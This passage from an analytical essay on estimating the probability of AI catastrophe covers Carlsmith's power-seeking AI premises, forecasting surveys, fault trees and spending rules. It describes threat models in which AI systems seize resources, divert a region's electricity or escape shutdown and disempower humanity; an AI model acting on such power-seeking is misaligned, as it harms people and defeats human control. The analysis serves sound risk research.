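The total probability is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. If all the routes share a cause, such as a failure to control what AI systems aim for, the total may be much closer to 5% than to 10%.

Overlap also affects how much blocking a route lowers the total probability. If no two routes ever happen together, blocking the 3% route lowers the total from 10% to 7%. If the 3% route happens only when the 5% route does too, blocking it doesn't lower the total.

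Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the same ordering method to sort events in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all people. The first category covers events in which nobody intended to kill. In the other four, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intended to kill. Every such event fits at least one category, and they count it under the first that fits. People have to prevent all five kinds of event to survive.

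Their story for the first category is a resource catastrophe that the five-step chain does not cover. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs, and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and most starve. Markets and laws transfer the resources people need, without any AI system setting out to seize them.

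### Conditions for doom and conditions for survival

Carlsmith accepted that his six premises left out some routes. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complained more broadly that the form of the list pushed the answer down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, and multiplying *n* such steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, with Carlsmith's 5% between them.

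Carlsmith had also reworded his premises as ways for things to go well, but Soares thought this missed the point. In the reworded version, any one piece of good luck is still enough for survival. Six premises at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is the same bias as in the original wording. Soares wanted a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%). These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these numbers weren't his own. His estimates for Carlsmith's premises came to 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise version.

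One reply is that the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, so a consistent person gets the same answer from either list. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a blog post replying to Soares, adds that any event can be written as a set of conditions that must all hold or as a set of alternatives. The form alone doesn't show how likely the event is, since ten conditions that are each 99% likely still have at least a 90% chance of all holding.

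Carlsmith replied to Soares that the survival list assumes people need all three conditions to survive, which is far from certain. They might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose people are sure to survive if all three conditions hold and have a 30% chance if at least one fails. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about twice as high as before.

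Carlsmith also thought some arguments do contain many separate conditions. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the argument for an AI catastrophe had at least two or three such conditions, and he doubted that the routes he had left out made up half the total risk.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares gave a longer list of about fifteen conditions for survival, covering world politics, technical research and the organizations that build AI. For example, researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and the leading organization must not leak its technology. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he conceded that the conditions were correlated. He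 wrote that however many conditions he listed, the chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

Given that concession, the length of the list does little to support the 90%. Most of the support comes from one judgment, that people will handle AI as badly as Soares thinks they handled COVID-19. A commenter called titotal also noticed an unstated premise, that an early AI system with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. If that is false, people could fail to meet many of the fifteen conditions and still survive.

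Soares is still right that to check a list of conditions for doom, people have to start again and ask what survival would require, rather than turn the same list around. According to one of Carlsmith's reviewers, this might change the answer because such a list encourages readers to picture one dangerous system, while lasting safety requires that no developer ever releases one.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* combines the two views by separating the risk from a single project from the risk over all projects. For the first project to build artificial general intelligence, it gives these probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold:

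- The system has a reason to take over if its goals are wrong (35%).
- Its developers fail to give it the right goals (25%).
- It gets access to the outside world (75%).
- It is powerful enough to succeed (80%).

The product is about 5%. But people have to avoid this outcome with every later project too, and the post puts the total risk at about 25%. If the projects were independent and equally risky, six would bring the total above 25% and fifty would bring it to 93%. The post's estimate is much lower because it reflects an expectation that the projects' outcomes will be highly correlated and that later developers will get better at controlling their systems.

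### Using both lists

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity could escape destruction by AI: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve, or people can reliably detect and disable any that do have such a goal. Cappelen and colleagues treat these as layers of safety and estimate the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They multiply these chances to get the probability of doom. If every layer had a 50% chance of failing, that probability would be about 6%.

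The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that this method and Carlsmith's err in opposite directions. People who list routes to doom may miss some, so their total is a lower limit on the probability of doom, while people who list routes to survival may miss some and so arrive at an upper limit. Dung's example of a neglected route to survival is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none under human control, in which each prevents the others from taking over.

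Cappelen and colleagues would count that world under detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Dung replies that putting a scenario in a category doesn't help unless the person estimating the category's probability considered that scenario. For the same reason, adding "or something else" to either list makes it complete but gives no way to estimate the probability of that last item.

Dung proposes making both lists and comparing them. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, at least one estimate is wrong. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower limit, and the 2.6% that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog calculated from five ways to escape is an upper limit. These limits conflict, though the comparison is rough because the two writers estimated slightly different outcomes. Two people may simply disagree, but the same conflict between one person's lists would reveal a mistake. Two lists that agree could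 still both be wrong, because the limits are only as good as the estimates behind them.

Grossi (2025) also argues, in *What are the odds?*, that someone with no idea whether each survival layer will hold should give doom a higher probability than the simple calculation suggests, because of how the layers relate to one another.

### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

People can also overestimate the probability of a catastrophe by combining many routes that they have each overestimated. Suppose a catastrophe has ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The chance of at least one occurring is about 5%. Someone who feels that any estimate below 5% would be overconfident will give each route 5% and get a total of about 40%.

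The error is easy to miss because people rarely do the calculation. They list many ways things could go wrong, call the case "disjunctive" (any one would be enough), and leave the listener to conclude that disaster is likely. Some of the routes may also be the same event under different names, such as "AI hacks the power companies" and "AI cuts off the electricity".

The remedy is to give each route a probability that counts only the cases no earlier route covers. As with steps, splitting a route into parts should not change the total. If there is a 3% chance that an AI system seizes a power grid somewhere, ten separate regions can't each have a 3% chance unless the seizures always happen together.

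### Fault trees and event trees

Most disasters have several possible causes, and each cause may require several conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, gives the example of a disaster that happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Safety engineers have drawn diagrams of such combinations for decades. The first large-scale use was a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

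A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backward to its causes. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any of which is enough. A small tree for a resource catastrophe has an OR gate at the top, with three routes below it:

- *Seizure.* A far more capable AI system exists, AND it tries to take resources that people depend on, AND people fail to stop it before they die or permanently lose control.
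- *Diversion.* An AI system no more capable than a skilled person runs a region's electricity supply, AND it diverts power to its own work, AND people can't restore the supply in time to prevent deaths. They can't restore it if there is no backup that works without the AI, OR if they notice too late.
- *Gradual dependence.* AI systems earn and spend most of the world's income, AND they outbid people for farmland and energy, AND people no longer have the political power to change the rules.

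Seizure is a shortened version of the earlier chain. Diversion requires no self-improvement, and gradual dependence could follow from decades of ordinary progress. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise conclude that an existential catastrophe does not require AI systems to improve their successors, and that such improvement would not be enough by itself to cause one.

Engineers then look for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of failures that would cause the disaster. This tree has four: one for seizure, one for gradual dependence, and two for diversion, which would cause the disaster if either the backup were missing or detection came late.

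Suppose, for example, that the chance of an AI system running such a supply is 60%, the chance that it then diverts power is 10%, and the chance that there is no backup is 25%. If there is a backup, suppose the chance that people notice too late is one in three. The chance that they can't restore the supply is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3, or 50%, and the probability of the route is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3%. Guaranteeing a backup would lower the probability of the route to 2%. It might also help against seizure, if the lack of a backup is one reason people couldn't shut down a more capable system.

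An *event tree* runs forward from the first thing that goes wrong. Imagine 100 cases in which an AI system starts diverting power. In 25 there is no backup, and people die. The other 75 have a backup, and people notice the problem in time in 50 of them and too late in 25. So half of the 100 cases end in deaths, as in the fault tree. The event tree makes it easier to see the order of events and where people could still step in.

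### What these trees can't do yet

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts that focused on cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and some forms of losing control of AI. They found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so results are hard to compare when two groups model the same danger differently. Most models treat their inputs as independent, which they consider rarely justified. The work of checking this assumption grows quickly, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

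Most models also describe a fixed situation, whereas attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. This is a serious problem for modeling gradual dependence. As people hand over more work, they lose the skills to do it themselves, which gives them a reason to hand over still more. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probabilities, can't represent this loop in their standard form.

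The hardest problem is checking the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Nobody can list all the ways AI could fail either, so many of the totals are lower limits. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of the risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, and for many decisions that matters more than the size of the risk.

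A good tree should also include permanent losses that happen without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki give these losses a separate term in their formula and insist that anyone who drops it must explicitly assume it is zero. Gradual dependence could be one such loss if people kept their formal authority but could no longer run anything without AI.

They also warn against judging a safeguard only by how often people recover from the catastrophes that still happen. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability and half of the possible catastrophes would be permanent, so the chance of a permanent loss by this route is 5%. A safeguard then reduces the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 5% to 1%, and of a permanent one from 5% to 4%. The total chance of a catastrophe falls to 5%, and 80% of those that remain are permanent. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe has therefore dropped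 from 50% to 20%, even though the safeguard has made a permanent loss less likely.

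## Estimating the probabilities and allowing for error

There are no past cases to count, so people have to estimate the risk by judgment. Several surveys since 2022 have collected these estimates, which often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, even among people who have spent weeks studying one another's reasons.

### The 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports survey answers from May and June 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also put the 2026 questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions.

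The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Another question concerned a much more severe outcome, a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Experts answered for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

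| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100, from any cause, at 15%.

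To get a single figure from the table, we need a probability for each scenario. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, the risk by 2100 would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. Evidence about how fast AI is improving therefore changes this figure, even if it has no bearing on what goals AI systems will have.

The superforecasters' median estimates for the same kind of catastrophe, without assuming any particular scenario, were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Superforecasters were thus slightly more confident than the experts that AI would cause a serious accident or attack, but they doubted that the harm would grow to a global scale. Their doubts were mostly about the later steps of the chain.

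None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of a resource catastrophe. They include disasters that people cause with AI, such as an engineered pandemic, but leave out both a permanent loss of control that kills nobody and a power diversion that kills a thousand people.

Definitions make a large difference even among experts. In a three-round survey in late 2025, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if developers and governments carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The institute's panel thought that if a major AI-driven event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance of such an event by 2050, that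 implies only about a 15% chance by 2031. Part of the gap is probably because the 24 risks included inequality and environmental harm, which can cause $100 billion in losses without any single event.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration

The gap between experts and superforecasters already existed in 2022, when the institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting how other forecasters would answer the long-run questions.

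The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Some superforecasters answered zero, and among the rest, the highest estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

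Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Many people in the effective altruism movement regard AI as a leading threat, and about 42% of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

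In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive method. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. This definition excluded permanent control of humanity by machines if the population and economy stayed above those levels.

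The median skeptic gave this a 0.1% chance at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the median among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The two groups agreed that the first step was likely. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at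 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to a chain that ends in 2070.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

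The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that they had no choice, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would come about, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader replied that needing an explanation doesn't make it more likely to be true, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

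### What the resolved questions show

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
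| The actual score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

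These errors are a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates for the first two steps, but doing so might not raise their estimate for the whole chain much. In one part of the tournament, superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed that very powerful AI would exist by 2070. So even if they had been certain of such AI, their estimate would have been below the experts' 3%.

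The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. It found almost no correlation, so we can't use accuracy on the resolved questions to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

People who expect rapid progress make mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the answers of 421 people, three-quarters of whom thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers had more than a 10% chance of causing extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for most tests of AI ability were close. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Someone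 who overestimates public concern in this way will probably also overestimate public resistance to dangerous AI, and so underestimate the chance that people fail to stop it.

### How the wording changes the answer

The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

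The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. People usually see percentages for fairly likely things, such as election results, and "one in a million" for lotteries. Someone who only means "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. The answers are therefore almost useless as measurements of risk.

Experts and superforecasters would probably change their answers less, since many had already thought about the numbers and are more used to probabilities. But they had also read background material that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. A survey that asks experts about low probabilities should therefore test several formats and show different people different examples.

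### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Estimating the probability of each step is more informative than estimating only the overall probability. Ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave both an overall probability and enough step-by-step estimates to compare.

| Premise | Reviewers' median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes feasible by 2070. | 65% | 10% to 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 20% to 90% |
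| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 64% | 10% to 95% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 57% | 0.5% to 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 90% | 50% to 98% |

The reviewers' medians for the first, second and fourth premises are almost the same as Carlsmith's figures, while their medians for the third and fifth are well above the 40% he gave each. Multiplying the six medians gives almost 10%, about twice his total, but the median of the reviewers' own totals is only about 3%.

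The difference arises because one low number is enough to make a total low, and the reviewers doubted different premises. David Wallace gave the first premise 10%, Ben Garfinkel gave the third 15%, an anonymous reviewer gave the fourth 10%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fifth 20%. These doubts don't show in the median for each premise because most of the other reviewers didn't share them.

A reviewer's overall estimate can also differ from the product of their estimates for each premise. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. At the other extreme, Thorstad gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million.

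### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, another puts it at 20%, and we find them equally credible. The ordinary average, or mean, is about 10%. The *geometric mean*, which is the square root of their product, is 1.4%. It is midway between the two estimates in terms of ratios, at about 14 times the lower one and one-fourteenth of the higher one.

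We can see which to use by imagining 2,000 worlds. In half of them, the first forecaster is right and one world in a thousand suffers a catastrophe. In the other half, the second is right and 200 in a thousand do. That makes 201 catastrophes in 2,000 worlds, or just over 10%.

An insurer would also have to use the arithmetic mean, because expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If the policy pays $1 million, the average payout is $100,500. An insurer that charged $14,000, based on the geometric mean of 1.4%, would lose about $86,000 per policy on average.

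The geometric mean can still be useful in forming an opinion. If two people have the same evidence and differ only because each makes random errors, a figure between their estimates may be better than either. But anyone who uses 1.4% for this reason has to believe that the risk is about 1.4%, rather than that it has an even chance of being 20%.

The mean depends heavily on how credible we find the high estimate. If we gave the second forecaster only a 1-in-20 chance of being right, the mean would fall from 10% to 1.1%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely low estimates. For the ten reviewers' totals, the mean is 12.4% and the geometric mean is 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad's very low total raises the mean only to 13.8% but more than triples the geometric mean, to 4.4%.

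### The 1.6% estimate in "‘Dissolving’ AI Risk"

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, argued that people concerned about AI were overestimating the danger because they had ignored how uncertain each step was. Its author, a health economist, asked 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk to estimate probabilities for steps based on Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from an AI out of human control. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall chance averaged 23.2%.

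The author then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the picks to get an overall probability. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which is similar to the geometric mean of the probabilities when the probabilities are small.

A two-step example shows what happened. Suppose half the respondents give each step 10% and the other half give it 90%. There are four equally likely combinations:

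| First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Three of the four totals are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. Their ordinary mean is 25%, which is also the product of the average answers, 50% and 50%. The two figures always match when the simulation picks the answers independently. Apart from random variation, the 5,000 totals must therefore average 18.7%, the figure the essay was meant to correct. An expected-value decision uses this average, which the simulation did not lower.

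Picking the answers independently is also a weakness, and the essay acknowledges that its method fails if the steps are correlated. If the respondents' answers were positively correlated, as those of Carlsmith's reviewers were, the mean would be above 18.7%.

The essay is still right that an average can hide two very different situations. If the risk is either close to zero or above 50%, depending on something we could find out, it may be well worth paying to find out before choosing an expensive policy. In the simulation, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power.

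### How much weight to give other forecasters

A blogger's estimate from 2026 shows how much can depend on whom we trust. The blogger went through 11 claims, any of which would undermine the case for doom, gave each a probability, and calculated a 42.22% chance of doom. The superforecasters in the 2026 survey had given AI only a 0.88% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. The blogger gave their figure a weight of 60%:

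0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

A year earlier, the same blogger's final estimate had been 3.38%. It rose mainly because the blogger stopped applying several large reductions, not because of new evidence about AI. One of those reductions was based on the apparent calm of AI companies and government officials. The figure from the 11 claims rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, and even with the old figure, the new formula would have given 15.5%.

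| Weight on the superforecasters | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 3% |

The blogger admits that the 60% weight on superforecasters is largely arbitrary. The blogger didn't set it higher mainly because superforecasters' track record is on short-term, repeatable questions and because they badly underestimated AI progress. Both are fair points, but nobody has tested the blogger's own method on catastrophes either. The choice of average matters as much as the weight, since a geometric mean with the same weights would give about 4%.

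Two decimal places also suggest far more precision than an estimate like this can have. A range of 3% to 35%, depending on how far the estimator trusts the superforecasters, would be more informative than 17.42%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability because the risk really is tiny or because the reasoning contains a mistake. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg explained how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper about risks such as a disaster at a particle accelerator. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

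P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a chain of steps gives a probability of one in a million, and we are 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, we would put the risk at 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the argument is wrong. Checking the multiplication again would hardly help, but checking the assumptions might.

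Experts have made serious mistakes of this kind. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the explosion, an error that more careful arithmetic would not have corrected.

We can apply the formula to Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million. Suppose we are 99% confident in the reasoning behind his figures and would put the risk at 1% if that reasoning were wrong. The corrected estimate is again about 1 in 10,000, roughly 500 times his own. If we would instead put the risk at 0.01%, the corrected estimate is about 1 in 800,000.

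So the correction depends on P(X|not A), the probability we would give X if we knew that the argument had failed. We need separate reasons for this probability, because a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If we had other good reasons to think the risk was one in a million, a flaw in this argument would not change our estimate.

The correction can also lower a high estimate. Suppose an argument gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, but we think there is only a 60% chance that the argument is sound, and we would put the risk at 5% if it is not. The corrected estimate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%, or 59%. In general, the correction moves an estimate toward the figure we would give without the argument.

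People can also easily correct for the same doubt twice. If someone assigns 40% to the step about goals partly because the theory of instrumental convergence might be wrong, the total already reflects that doubt. Any further correction should cover only what the steps leave out, such as a missing route to catastrophe, an overlooked dependence between steps or a badly defined outcome.

### The case against using these probabilities

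The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they decline to quantify their own predictions and call for policies that reduce uncertainty.

The main argument against relying on probability estimates for human extinction through AI comes from a 2024 essay. A probability can come from the frequency of similar events, as when an insurer counts car accidents. It can also come from a well-tested theory or from somebody's judgment. Human extinction through AI has no suitable record of past cases and no theory precise enough to yield a number. That leaves judgment, and nobody has a track record of predicting rare disasters that would show whose judgment to trust.

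The usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly help to show whether someone estimates small probabilities well. The common Brier score penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between it and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 per question. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% gets a penalty only 0.00008 higher per question, on average, than one who says 0.1%. A person could therefore overestimate the chances of rare disasters tenfold for decades and still have an excellent score.

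Some leading forecasting researchers share part of this concern. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They wanted to improve the tournaments rather than give them up.

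One reply is that a government's decisions imply a judgment about the risk even if it refuses to name a number. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the risk were too low, or too hard to reduce, to justify the cost, while one that bans a technology is acting as if the risk were high. Stating a probability at least lets other people question it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that when a government restricts what people may build, it should give citizens reasons that those who disagree can examine, and "the median expert says 5%" gives them little to examine. A private donor who acts on a doubtful estimate risks only their own money. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a research grant.

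Unreliable numbers can also be useful for comparisons. An article from ScienceAlert suggests reading them as relative ranks. Ord, for example, puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid strike at one in a million, from climate change at one in a thousand and from AI with the wrong goals at one in ten. The article's author would rank AI much lower, so the order is also open to dispute. Comparisons by the same person are probably more reliable. An expert who puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid may be wrong about both figures but right that rapid progress is much more dangerous.

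The critique is strongest against decisions that depend on a precise figure. If a policy is worthwhile at 6% but not at 4%, none of these surveys can settle whether to adopt it. If it is worthwhile at any probability above one in ten thousand, the disagreement between 0.12% and 20% doesn't affect the decision. But showing that an estimate is unreliable doesn't show that the risk is low, because the true figure could be higher or lower.

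## Valuing the harm and finding what spending is justified

As with the bicycle lock, the case for spending on prevention depends on the absolute risk reduction it achieves, not on the size of the expected loss. To set a budget, we also need a rule for when to stop spending and a value for the lives at stake.

### The spending rule

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI system diverts a region's electricity and causes $50 billion in damage, including the value assigned to lives lost. The government can fund three programs in order, each costing $10 million.

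| Program | Risk afterward | Reduction | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.90% | 0.10 points | $50 million |
| Second | 1.87% | 0.03 points | $15 million |
| Third | 1.86% | 0.01 points | $5 million |

Only the first two are worth funding. Together the three cost $30 million and prevent $70 million of expected damage, so someone who looked only at the totals would fund all of them and lose $5 million on the third.

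Spending should continue as long as the next dollar's reduction in probability, multiplied by the dollar value of the harm, exceeds one dollar. The initial risk matters mainly because no program can remove more than the whole risk. A program that removes a tenth of the risk also achieves a much smaller absolute reduction if the initial risk is small.

### The value of a statistical life

To apply the rule to deaths, we need to express them in dollars. Governments do this by using what people would pay to slightly lower their own risk of dying, rather than by pricing any particular person's life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2021) that its policies typically make a small risk slightly smaller for a large number of people. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000.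 Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. This $10 million is the *value of a statistical life*. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much more employers pay for dangerous work and how much people spend on products such as smoke alarms.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Economists writing about AI often use $10 million.

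At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A program costing $1 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability that they all die by about 3 in 10 million ($1 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion). This is equivalent to each American paying about $3 to lower their chance of dying by 3 in 10 million. At $14.2 million per life, the program would break even at about 2 in 10 million.

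The required reduction is much larger for a smaller catastrophe.

| Outcome prevented | Reduction at which $1 billion breaks even |
|---|---|
| All Americans die. | 3 in 10 million |
| A tenth of Americans die. | 3 in 1 million |
| A thousand Americans die. | 10 percentage points |

A permanent loss of control in which nobody dies is also a resource catastrophe, but the value of a statistical life doesn't apply to it. Someone who thinks such a loss is half as bad as death could double the first figure to 6 in 10 million, but that would be an ethical and political judgment that can't be derived from wage studies.

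The method also gives the most that anyone should pay to remove a risk completely. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies this kind of valuation to forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament. The figures below use the tournament's median probabilities of extinction caused by AI, a value of $10 million for each American life, and no discounting.

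| Period | Superforecasters | Most worth paying | AI experts | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | $3.4 billion | 0.02% | $680 billion |
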